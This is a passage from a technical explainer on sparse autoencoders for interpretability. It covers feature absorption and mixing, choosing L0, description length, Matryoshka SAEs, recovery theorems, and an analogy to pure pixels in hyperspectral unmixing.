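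Negative mixing would be common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect such mixtures help explain why steering models with SAE latents often works poorly. Adding a mixed latent to a model's activation pushes the activation towards combinations of features that never occurred in its training.

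They also prove that if some inputs contain more than k features, a TopK SAE with the true atoms isn't even at a local minimum of the squared error. The proof covers perpendicular features and a tied encoder with no biases. It requires only that features sometimes occur together, whereas in the experiments uncorrelated features didn't mix at all. The decoder bias probably explains the difference. As in the hedging experiment with independent features, a bias can add back the average of whatever the latents leave out, so mixing features lowers the error only when they are correlated.

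#### The ground-truth SAE on the usual plot

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the method with less error at the same L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE whose encoder and decoder contained exactly the 50 true features, varied only how many latents could fire, and compared it on such a plot with SAEs trained at each L0.

Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the true features did. At the lowest L0 settings, their latents hardly resembled any feature. A researcher who compared training methods by plotting reconstruction error against L0 would therefore reject one that recovered the true features. Such plots are the standard evidence that a new kind of SAE is an improvement, so gains at low L0 may partly reflect better mixing of features within latents.

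Setting L0 too high also caused problems, but milder ones than setting it too low. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5.

#### A proxy for the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary. If several atoms contain part of the same extra feature, they point in more similar directions than they should. For example, if the true features are perpendicular and two atoms of length one each contain 0.3 of a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of zero. They used the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms as a proxy for this mixing. In the toy model with 50 features, this average was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs also settled near an L0 of 11 for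 a wide range of penalties.

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. In both models, the bend just before the sharp rise was at an L0 of about 200. SAEs near that L0 also did best on a set of more than 100 classification tasks in which a simple classifier could use only a few latents. Most SAEs in a large public collection have an L0 below 100.

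The classification results are useful because they don't depend on the proxy, but they measure how well latents match human-chosen labels, not how well they recover the model's features. The proxy assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular. If a model gives related concepts similar directions, a correct dictionary won't have the lowest possible score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the proxy mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to fire too rarely and others too often.

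A correct L0 doesn't fully solve absorption either. It removes the reward for absorption, but both dictionaries in the animal-and-dog example then reach zero error, as they did for a TopK SAE with k = 2, so the loss doesn't favour either one.

### SAEs as compression

One response is to ask whether the loss should count active latents at all. Suppose someone wants to send activations to a colleague who already has the dictionary. The message for each activation consists of the code and a correction for the remaining error. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance σ² in every dimension, and each active latent takes b bits to send, the length of the message is

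b·L0 + ‖x − x̂‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + a constant

Multiplying the description length by 2σ² ln 2 gives the usual SAE loss with an L0 penalty, where λ = 2σ²b ln 2. So the standard loss already measures description length, under the crude assumption that every active latent takes the same number of bits, b, to encode.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the bits more carefully. They look for the shortest code that keeps the error below a fixed tolerance, without encoding the error itself. An active latent in a dictionary of D atoms takes about log₂ D bits to identify, plus some bits for its value, so a wider dictionary needs more bits per active latent. For a public SAE on GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and 65 active at a time, they calculate about 1,400 bits per token, compared with about 5,400 for sending the 768 entries of the activation directly. Giving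 every possible input its own latent would reduce L0 to 1 but take about 14,000 bits. Minimising description length therefore rules out the extreme dictionary that Gao and colleagues warned about, with unlimited atoms and one active latent per input.

It can also disagree with L0 about merging. A latent that is either on or off, and on with probability p, takes on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Adding this up over the latents in the earlier examples gives:

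| Features | Latents | Average L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 20%, triangle 20%, both 4% | separate | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| | with "red triangle" added | 0.36 | 1.51 |
| Red 20%, triangle 20%, both 15% | separate | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| | with "red triangle" added | 0.25 | 1.18 |
| Animal 40%, dog 10% | true | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| | absorbed | 0.40 | 1.35 |

The merged latent lowers L0 in both red-triangle cases, but it lowers description length only when the two features are strongly correlated. Minimising description length still doesn't prevent absorption here, and with this way of counting, the dictionary with absorption has a shorter description whenever the general feature occurs on less than half of inputs.

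Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code to deal with this. The sender first states whether "animal" is present and, if it is, whether the animal is a dog. This takes 1.30 bits, less than either code in the table, so they recommend SAEs with a tree structure. However, a hierarchical code also works for the absorbed dictionary. The sender first states whether the input is an animal other than a dog and, if not, whether it is a dog. This also takes 1.30 bits, because there are only three kinds of input and any code that fully exploits their frequencies has the same length. The tree favours the true dictionary only because its designer decided that "animal" comes first.

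#### Is a short description a good explanation?

Ayonrinde and colleagues argue for preferring SAEs that give shorter descriptions, as long as people can understand each latent without knowing which others are active. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two otherwise equal explanations is better, and note that models with shorter descriptions often generalise better. On images of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share, which are probably what a person would pick as the parts of a digit. Denser SAEs learned small fragments, and sparser ones learned something close to whole digits.

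The argument against description length is that it depends on the statistics of the data, which may have little to do with how a network works. The first two cases in the table differ only in how often "red" and "triangle" occur together. A model could store the two features in the same directions and use them in the same way in both cases, but the shortest description would change. Bricken and colleagues similarly warned that latents might reflect patterns in the text alone. The digit experiment can't resolve this, because its SAEs worked on the images themselves and there was no model whose features they could have missed.

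Ayonrinde and colleagues don't promise that the shortest description contains the true features. Minimising description length is a reasonable objective for someone who wants a compact account of the activations, and a better one than L0. But it gives only weak evidence about which features the model uses, unless the model was itself under pressure to store its features economically in a similar code. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also point out that the method compares SAEs with nearly equal error, so it can't choose the L0 for a dictionary of a given size.

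### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the loss so that absorption costs something. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m of them must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, for several values of m. Bussmann and colleagues use the loss

L(x) = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. They also include a small standard term that revives dead latents.

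In the animal-and-dog example, suppose the levels are m = 1 and m = 2 and the animal latent comes first. With the true dictionary, the first latent misses only the dog part on 10% of inputs, so the errors at the two levels sum to 0.1. With the absorbed dictionary, the first latent does not fire on dogs and misses the whole activation, which has a squared length of 2, so the errors sum to 0.2. If each level also has an L0 penalty, the true dictionary has the lower loss as long as λ is below 0.5.

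Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with five nested levels, the smallest of which had 2,048 latents. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from their reconstructions as from the others, despite their larger reconstruction error. They also did better in tests where researchers switched off the latents for one concept and checked that classifiers for other concepts still worked. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's.

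The drop in absorption is large and was measured on a real model, but the absorption rate only measures whether a latent fires where it should. It would miss hedging, which changes an atom's direction without stopping the latent from firing. Hedging is a concern here because the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs. In the example, tilting the first atom about 9 degrees towards f₂, while keeping the second perpendicular to the first, reduces the summed error from 0.100 to 0.084 without changing L0. The Matryoshka loss no longer favours the absorbed dictionary, but the true dictionary still doesn't minimise it.

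Chanin and colleagues describe this as trading absorption for hedging, and propose giving the inner levels less weight. If the inner level in the example has weight β, lowering β reduces the tilt. It also lowers the largest λ at which the true dictionary beats the absorbed one, which is β/(1 + β). With β = 0.25, the best tilt is about 4 degrees and the limit on λ is 0.2, compared with 0.5 at β = 1. In their own toy model, with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary.

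On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each one 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level. The resulting SAE did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and one of two tests of whether latents isolate a concept. On the other test, heavier inner levels did better, and they couldn't explain why. They don't expect a single weight to balance the two errors for every feature, since the right balance depends on how often the features occur.

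Nesting latents in a fixed order penalises absorption, but nesting them by strength of activation can encourage it. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) averages the reconstruction errors from using only the most active latent, the two most active, and so on up to K. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE matched or beat separately trained SAEs at several sparsity levels, and its interpretability score hardly fell as more latents became active. The paper did not test for absorption. Its loss would encourage absorption in the animal-and-dog example, because the absorbed dictionary can reconstruct a dog exactly from the most active latent alone and the true dictionary can't.

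A more direct approach is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) lets a specific latent fire only when its general latent does, and adds a second condition that links the two in the reconstruction. The paper reports that this method learns many more hierarchical pairs than existing SAEs and stays competitive on standard benchmarks. The firing rule prevents the plain form of absorption, since "dog" can't fire unless "animal" does, but it assumes that the features form a tree. A hierarchy also doesn't make the learned features stable. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear in different runs or at different sparsity levels.

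## When minimising the loss recovers the true features

Long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, mathematicians studied a simpler version of the recovery problem in which the dictionary D is already known. Suppose an activation x = Dz has a code z with at most k nonzero entries. If a different code with at most k nonzero entries gives the same activation, the activation alone doesn't determine which code is right. An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well, so it needs at least the conditions that rule this out.

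### Sparse codes for a known dictionary

If two such codes z and z′ give the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0, where z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. The code is therefore unique if every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions always contains some dependent sets. With the three clock-face arrows, for example, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activation. Requiring non-negative strengths removes this particular ambiguity, but larger dictionaries have many others.

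Coherence, written μ, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. It is 0.5 for the clock-face arrows and zero for perpendicular atoms. Low coherence keeps small sets of atoms independent. To see why, suppose 2k atoms of length one, with weights w₁ to w₂ₖ, sum to zero, and let w₁ be the largest weight in absolute value. The inner product of this sum with d₁ gives

w₁ = −(w₂ d₂·d₁ + … + w₂ₖ d₂ₖ·d₁)

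The right side has 2k − 1 terms, each no larger than μ|w₁|, so (2k − 1)μ must be at least 1. Codes with k nonzero entries are therefore unique whenever (2k − 1)μ < 1.

This test is too strict for most SAEs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active latents per input. By the Welch bound, any dictionary of that size has a coherence of at least 0.033, so the test can guarantee unique codes only up to 15 active latents.

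The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at whole sets of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k nonzero entries. This means that decoding a sparse code roughly preserves its length, which happens when any k atoms are nearly perpendicular. For two atoms with cosine similarity c, the smallest possible δ is |c|, so any two clock-face arrows have δ = 0.5. All three together have δ = 1, because the code (1, 1, 1) decodes to zero.

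If the property holds for codes with 2k nonzero entries and δ is below 1, two different codes with k nonzero entries can't give the same activation. If two such codes, z and z′, both reconstruct the same activation to within a distance ε, then D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε, and the property implies that the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Checking the property directly is infeasible for a dictionary the size of an SAE's, since 4,096 atoms have more than 10⁹⁶ subsets of 40. The property also gives no method for learning the dictionary. Shi and colleagues caution that a wider dictionary provides more candidate directions but doesn't establish that any of them is a feature of the model, and that each recovery guarantee needs checking against the features and encoder it assumes.

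### Recovery when features are extremely rare

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the features and their strengths together. They write x for the list of true strengths and x_p for the activation, with

x_p = W_p x

where each column of W_p is the direction of one feature. Every feature is absent with probability S, independently of the others. Their SAE has no biases, uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder, and minimises squared error without a sparsity penalty. Its code is x_m = ReLU(W_m x_p) and its reconstruction is W_mᵀx_m. Full recovery means that x_m equals x, apart from the order of the latents and any extra ones that never fire.

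Their closed-form solution, W_m = W_pᵀ, gives each latent the direction of one true feature. They state that this minimises the loss if the SAE has at least as many latents as features and the features that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

An SAE with this perfect dictionary can still return the wrong code. In their first example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths x = (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The last two features mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The pre-activations are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.2, and the ReLU turns them into the code (0.5, 0.2, 0) instead of x.

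| | Code | Squared error on the activation | L0 | L1 | Squared error on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | 0 | 3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| SAE | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.28 |

The SAE's code reconstructs the activation exactly and has a lower L0 and L1 than the true code, so any standard SAE loss would be lower for it, or at best equal. Someone reading the SAE's code would conclude that the first feature is the strongest, although it is the weakest.

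A better loss couldn't correct this code, because the activation contains only the difference between the last two strengths. The strengths (0.5, 3.2, 3.0) would produce the same activation. The language model's later layers can't use this activation to tell these cases apart either, so the SAE's code is wrong about the input but omits nothing those layers could get from the activation. The sparse code is a reasonable guess when features are rare. If each feature is absent 99% of the time, both members of the opposite pair are present in only 0.5% of the inputs that contain either one, compared with a third if each is absent half the time.

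Another of their examples has three directions 120 degrees apart. The one-layer encoder is part of the cause there, as it was with the clock-face arrows.

Cui and colleagues' positive result holds in the limit as S approaches 1, where almost every nonzero activation contains a single feature. They assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. When only feature i is present, its latent gives the correct strength, and every other pre-activation is zero or negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. The solution W_pᵀ therefore has zero error and recovers x. They also prove that no other solution does as well when the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features.

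### How much superposition the theorems allow

The assumption about inner products puts a tight limit on the number of features. In d dimensions, at most 2d nonzero vectors can have pairwise non-positive inner products. To prove this, pick one of the vectors, v, and remove from all the others their components along v. For two of the others, u and w, the inner product changes from u·w to

u·w − (u·v)(w·v)/‖v‖²

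Since u·v and w·v are both zero or negative, their product is non-negative, so the new inner product is still non-positive. At most one vector becomes zero, because two vectors pointing directly away from v would have a positive inner product with each other. Removing one dimension therefore removes at most two vectors, and the last dimension, a line, can contain at most two.

Under this assumption, superposition allows at most twice as many features as dimensions. Pythia-160M has 768-dimensional activations, so it could have no more than 1,536 features, yet Cui and colleagues gave their SAEs for this model 24,576 latents. Their simulation has 200 features in 20 dimensions, where the assumption allows 40. They found that each latent responded to fewer features on average as the features became rarer. This fits the general idea that sparsity helps, but it doesn't test the theorems, which don't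 apply to that many features.

An SAE with at least 2d latents, where d is the dimension of the activations, can reach zero squared error without learning any of the true features. It needs only one latent for each coordinate axis and one for its negative. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (1.5, −0.87) gets the code (1.5, 0, 0, 0.87), which reconstructs it exactly. The construction works for every activation and any choice of perpendicular axes, so reconstruction error alone cannot identify the true features. In Cui and colleagues' simulation, 40 of the 200 latents would be enough. At most 20 of these are active on any input, which is fewer than the average number of true features present when S is below 0.9, so an L0 penalty would also favour the axes in that range.

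The axis construction also shows that the closed-form theorem is too strong as stated. For opposite pairs, as in the first example, W_pᵀ has zero error and is a minimum. For the three clock-face directions, W_pᵀ leaves an error whenever two features are present, while four axis latents leave none. Even an SAE with only three latents can achieve a lower error than W_pᵀ by making its weights slightly larger. When two features both have strength 1, W_pᵀ reconstructs only half of the activation. Larger weights reduce that error and add almost none on the inputs that W_pᵀ already reconstructs exactly.

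The uniqueness theorem has a counterexample too. If the true features point up, down, left and right, four latents rotated by 45 degrees also reconstruct every input exactly. The published proof works through one two-dimensional case and extends the result to all others without argument.

Limiting the number of active latents rules out the rotated SAE, which needs two latents to represent one feature. If every input contains one feature and only one latent may fire, an SAE can reach zero error only if it has an atom along every feature's direction. An SAE with zero error and as many latents as features therefore has the correct dictionary. The assumption about inner products is also unnecessary, because with TopK and k = 1 the correct latent always has the largest pre-activation. The result still depends on inputs that contain only one feature, which researchers who separate the materials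 in satellite images call pure pixels.

Activations in language models are probably far from this limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, used a proxy to estimate an L0 of about 200 for two small models. Cui and colleagues conclude that, at realistic levels of sparsity, SAEs only approximate the true features, and propose reweighting the reconstruction error to improve the approximation.

### Local minima with mixed features

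Training can miss the true features even when they minimise the loss. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. To make the problem tractable, they approximate the loss by summing the errors on inputs that each contain one feature. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs every feature direction presented alone. When there are more latents than features, many solutions meet this condition, and some recover no features. The paper gives an example with four features in which the loss is nearly zero but none of the learned directions match a true feature.

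They also give a small example of a bad local minimum. The true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they never occur together, and only one of two latents may fire at a time. Suppose the first latent has encoder weights (1, 1) and the atom (0.5, 0.5), while the second latent is dead. Each feature then gets a code of 1 on the first latent and is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5). The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, or 1 in total, whereas using a separate latent for each feature would reduce it to zero. The gradient is zero because the atom is already the best compromise between the two features, and small changes to the encoder don't make the second latent fire, since the first still has the larger pre-activation.

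By the general theorem, every way of dividing the features among the latents that puts at least two features on one latent has a partial minimum with positive loss, provided some encoder can produce that division. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss as long as the same latents keep firing on the same features. There are 115,975 ways to divide ten features into groups, and all but one put at least two features together. One such division has a latent for Border Collies and another for all other dogs, so training could get stuck in something like absorption even where the loss doesn't favour it.

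The theorem doesn't show how often training ends at one of these points. Tang and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that restarting dead latents during training lowered the final loss. We would expect this if the restarts helped training leave a partial minimum, but a lower loss is not evidence that the learned features are closer to the true ones.

Their error bound for the approximate loss holds only if inputs contain at most one feature on average. Their benchmark has about ten features present in each input, out of 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents nevertheless recovered 85% of the features, counting a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. Their best matches had average similarities of 0.21 and 0.24 respectively, compared with about 0.15 expected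 from 16,000 random directions. So SAEs can recover features well beyond the limit of one per input, at least with mild superposition, but recovery depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity.

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, a penalty that ties some latents to directions a researcher already knows. On the benchmark, it raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6%. On activations from CLIP, a model of images and text, it raised the average similarity of the best matches from 0.52 to 0.85. But the CLIP test used the average activations for each image class both as anchors and as stand-ins for the true features, so this result depends on whether the model represents classes by their averages.

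### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues judge SAEs by whether separate training runs produce matching dictionaries and codes, ignoring differences in the order and sign of the latents. Most earlier work on stability compared only dictionaries.

A stable dictionary can still leave the codes undetermined. One proof constructs a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In a two-dimensional version, the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have zero error and an L0 of 2, so the loss of a TopK SAE is the same for both, even if every training run finds exactly these atoms. An L1 penalty would favour the last two atoms, but only because their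 coefficients are smaller.

The RIP excludes this dictionary because four atoms in a plane are linearly dependent. Nobody can check the full property, so Nelson and colleagues use an approximate version that covers only the combinations of atoms an SAE uses. For any two inputs, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only atoms active on at least one of them.

Under this condition, two SAEs with low enough reconstruction error have nearly the same atoms and codes, and the differences vanish as the error goes to zero. The theorem also requires that the strengths of the active latents vary enough and that, for each atom, there are two inputs whose active sets share only that atom. Nelson and colleagues formalised the main steps of the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. While doing this, they found that their original assumption about variation was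 too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

The requirement about overlaps fails for hierarchical features. "Dog" never occurs without "animal", so no two inputs share "dog" alone, and the theorem can't be used to distinguish the true cat-and-dog dictionary from the absorbed one. The theorem also requires much lower reconstruction error than SAEs reach in practice. Even with perpendicular atoms, 40 active latents and activations of length one, the proof needs every reconstruction to be within 0.007 of the activation. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had typical distances of about 0.4.

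#### Results for the identifiable SAE

The identifiable SAE (iSAE) changes the standard TopK design in two ways. It keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values, a rule called AbsTopK, so that one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty that pushes atoms likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. A second version, iSAE-ME, adds an encoder that refines its code over five steps.

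Nelson and colleagues trained each type several times, both on artificial data with 4,096 random feature directions and on activations from Pythia-160M. They matched the atoms from each pair of runs and measured two kinds of agreement. Atom agreement is the average absolute cosine similarity of the matched atoms. Active-latent agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

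| Data | SAE | Squared error | Agreement of atoms | Agreement of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

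On the artificial data, the stronger encoder produced almost perfectly stable codes from a mostly stable dictionary. The comparison with TopK is less fair, because the true feature strengths were negative half the time. A TopK SAE would need two latents per feature to represent them, and it had only one.

On Pythia-160M, AbsTopK without the penalty gave the most consistent results. Adding the penalty brought the atoms closer to perpendicular. The penalty also raised the agreement of active latents from 0.40 to 0.47 when a search algorithm chose the codes, but it made the SAE's own encoder less consistent. The multistep encoder had the lowest error and the least agreement, so better reconstruction didn't make the codes more reproducible. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. On DINOv2, a vision model, the penalty raised the agreement of the SAE's own codes from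 0.52 to 0.59.

The iSAE's more consistent codes also didn't make it more useful on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. It scored about the same as TopK at classifying inputs from a few latents, and somewhat worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier.

### Controlling how often latents fire

Firing rates can help identify the axis latents, which squared error can't rule out. An axis latent fires on roughly half of all inputs, while a latent for a rare feature should fire only when that feature occurs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this difference. In its experiments on artificial data, latents learned true features when they fired about as often as the features occurred. The match had to be closer when superposition was heavier.

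Bias adaptation trains the weights on squared error alone and controls sparsity through the biases, which the gradient doesn't affect. If a latent fires more often than a target rate p, the algorithm lowers its bias so that the latent fires on fewer inputs. If the latent almost never fires, the algorithm raises its bias.

Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this algorithm recovers every feature. Their result is about the course of training, not the minimum of the loss. The theorem assumes that there are n features with random directions and that each input contains exactly s of them, chosen at random and equally strong. If p is in a suitable range and there are enough latents, then with high probability every feature soon has at least one latent pointing in almost exactly its direction.

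"Enough" can be an enormous number. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the theorem requires

M ≳ n·p⁻ˢ

latents. With 1,000 features and three per input, the highest rate it allows is about p = 0.01, which gives 1,000 × 100³, or a billion latents. The theorem also doesn't say what the rest of those latents represent, or how a user could find the thousand good ones without knowing the features in advance.

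In practice, the algorithm needs far fewer. The full method, group bias adaptation (GBA), divides the latents into groups with different target rates, so that some can learn common features and others rare ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on 128 features in 42 dimensions, using SAEs with 8,192 latents. Half the inputs contained 3 features and the other half 20. These are the shares of features for which some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9:

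| Method | Features recovered |
|---|---|
| TopK, k = 20 | 98% |
| TopK, k = 30 | 24% |
| TopK, k = 50 | 23% |
| GBA, target rates from 0.1% to 50% | 100% |
| GBA, badly chosen target rates | 4% |

GBA thus avoids having to guess the number of features per input. Its target rates still have to suit the features, but the wide default range makes this easier than choosing k.

The evidence from language models is mixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, GBA reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity. Chen and colleagues also compared runs from different random starting points, counting a latent as consistent if its best match in the other run had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Only 0.37% of GBA's latents were consistent, compared with 0.32% of TopK's, or roughly 240 and 210 of the about 66,000 latents in each SAE. Nearly all the latents of both methods therefore changed from run to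 run.

On Gemma 2 2B, GBA had an absorption score of 0.004, compared with 0.016 for a Matryoshka SAE and 0.027 for TopK at a similar L0. The theorem doesn't explain this advantage, because its features have no hierarchy, so there is nothing to absorb. The target rates wouldn't prevent absorption in the animal-and-dog example either. They mainly stop a latent from firing too often, but the absorbed "animal" latent fires too rarely, on 30% of inputs when an animal is present in 40%.

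## Pure pixels in hyperspectral unmixing, and pure samples in activations

Several of these recovery results rely on inputs that contain only one feature. Such data points have long been useful in remote sensing, where researchers identify materials on the ground from satellite and aerial images. A hyperspectral camera records each pixel's spectrum, which is its brightness at many wavelengths, often more than a hundred. When a pixel covers several materials, its spectrum is a mixture of theirs. Hyperspectral unmixing is the task of recovering the spectrum of each material and its share of every pixel.

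### The linear mixing model

Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, give the example of a pixel that is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% trees. Under the linear mixing model, its spectrum is

y = 0.2e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.3e₃ + noise

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the spectra of pure water, soil and trees. The shares can't be negative, and they sum to one because the materials together cover the whole pixel. The model is accurate when each ray of light meets only one material on its way to the camera. It is less accurate when light bounces between finely mixed materials.

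The spectra of the materials correspond to an SAE's atoms, and the shares correspond to its code. Unlike the shares, an SAE's latents need not sum to any particular number. Images also usually contain far fewer materials than the camera has wavelengths, so there is no superposition. Both problems share the difficulty that the right components depend on the question. Rasti and colleagues point out that one user may want to treat brick as a material, while another wants to find the clay and sand in it.

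An exact fit doesn't identify the materials. *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder* (Lyu and Fu, 2021) shows this with the same invertible-matrix argument that Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied to activations. The rules about shares exclude many, but not all, of the alternative solutions. Suppose an image contains only soil and water, and every pixel is between 20% and 80% soil. Someone could take the spectra of the 80% and 20% pixels as those of the two pure materials. A pixel with 65% soil would then be 75% of the first spectrum and 25% of the second. Every pixel would fit exactly, with valid shares, even though both spectra are mixtures of soil and water.

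### Finding the corners when pure pixels exist

A pure pixel contains only one material. *Self-Dictionary Sparse Regression for Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2014) defines the pure-pixel assumption as the assumption that every material has at least one pure pixel in the image. The other pixels can be mixed.

The pure-pixel assumption helps because every pixel is a weighted average of the materials' spectra. With three materials, the pixels lie in a triangle whose corners are those spectra. With more, they lie in a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in more dimensions. If each material has a pure pixel, the corners are themselves data points, so finding the materials means finding the corners of the data cloud. Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that the general problem is difficult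 and has many solutions, but that pure pixels make it solvable in polynomial time.

The successive projection algorithm is one way to find the corners. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) divides it into two steps, which repeat until the algorithm has selected the desired number of pixels:

- Selection: choose the pixel whose vector is longest.
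- Projection: subtract from every pixel its component along the chosen one, so that the remainders are perpendicular to it.

Here is the algorithm applied to five pixels, each measured for brightness at three wavelengths in arbitrary units. The last three columns give the length of each pixel's vector before each selection.

| Pixel | Spectrum | Length at the start | After removing soil | After removing trees |
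|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil | (3, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Trees | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Water | (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Half soil, half trees | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0 |
| A third of each | (1.67, 1, 0.33) | 1.97 | 1.05 | 0.33 |

The soil pixel is the longest, so the algorithm selects it and removes its direction, which sets the first coordinate of every pixel to zero. The tree pixel is now the longest, and removing its direction sets the second coordinate to zero. The water pixel is then the longest. The algorithm never selects a mixture, even though both mixtures were originally longer than the water pixel.

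Gillis and Vavasis prove that this works on noiseless data. A weighted average of different vectors is shorter than the longest of them, so the longest pixel must be pure. The projection changes the materials' spectra but not their shares in each pixel, so the same argument applies at the next step. The proof requires linearly independent spectra, because otherwise removing some materials could also remove one the algorithm hasn't found yet.

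Fu and colleagues derive the same algorithm, successive projection, from sparse recovery. They use the pixels themselves as the dictionary and search greedily, adding one pixel at a time, for the smallest set that can rebuild all the others. The algorithm's guarantee requires pure pixels but not low coherence between atoms, the condition that was too strict for most SAEs.

Real images contain noise, which the algorithm tolerates up to a point. *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013) states a guarantee by Gillis and Vavasis that noise of length ε leads to an error of at most a constant times κ²ε, provided ε is small enough. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the matrix of spectra. It is 1 for perpendicular spectra of equal length and rises as the spectra become harder to tell apart. This is a worst-case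 bound, and slightly impure pixels often do little harm because they look like pure pixels with some noise. In simulations with ten minerals, Fu and colleagues found that the algorithm always selected the pixels closest to the true spectra as long as the purest pixel of each mineral was at least 85% pure.

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions is a bigger obstacle. Each projection removes one dimension, so in a 768-dimensional space, like the activations of Pythia-160M, the algorithm can make at most 768 selections. Some other corner-finding methods don't require linearly independent spectra, but Gillis and Vavasis warn that without this independence the data typically don't determine the shares, even if the corners are correct.

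### Minimum-volume fitting without pure pixels

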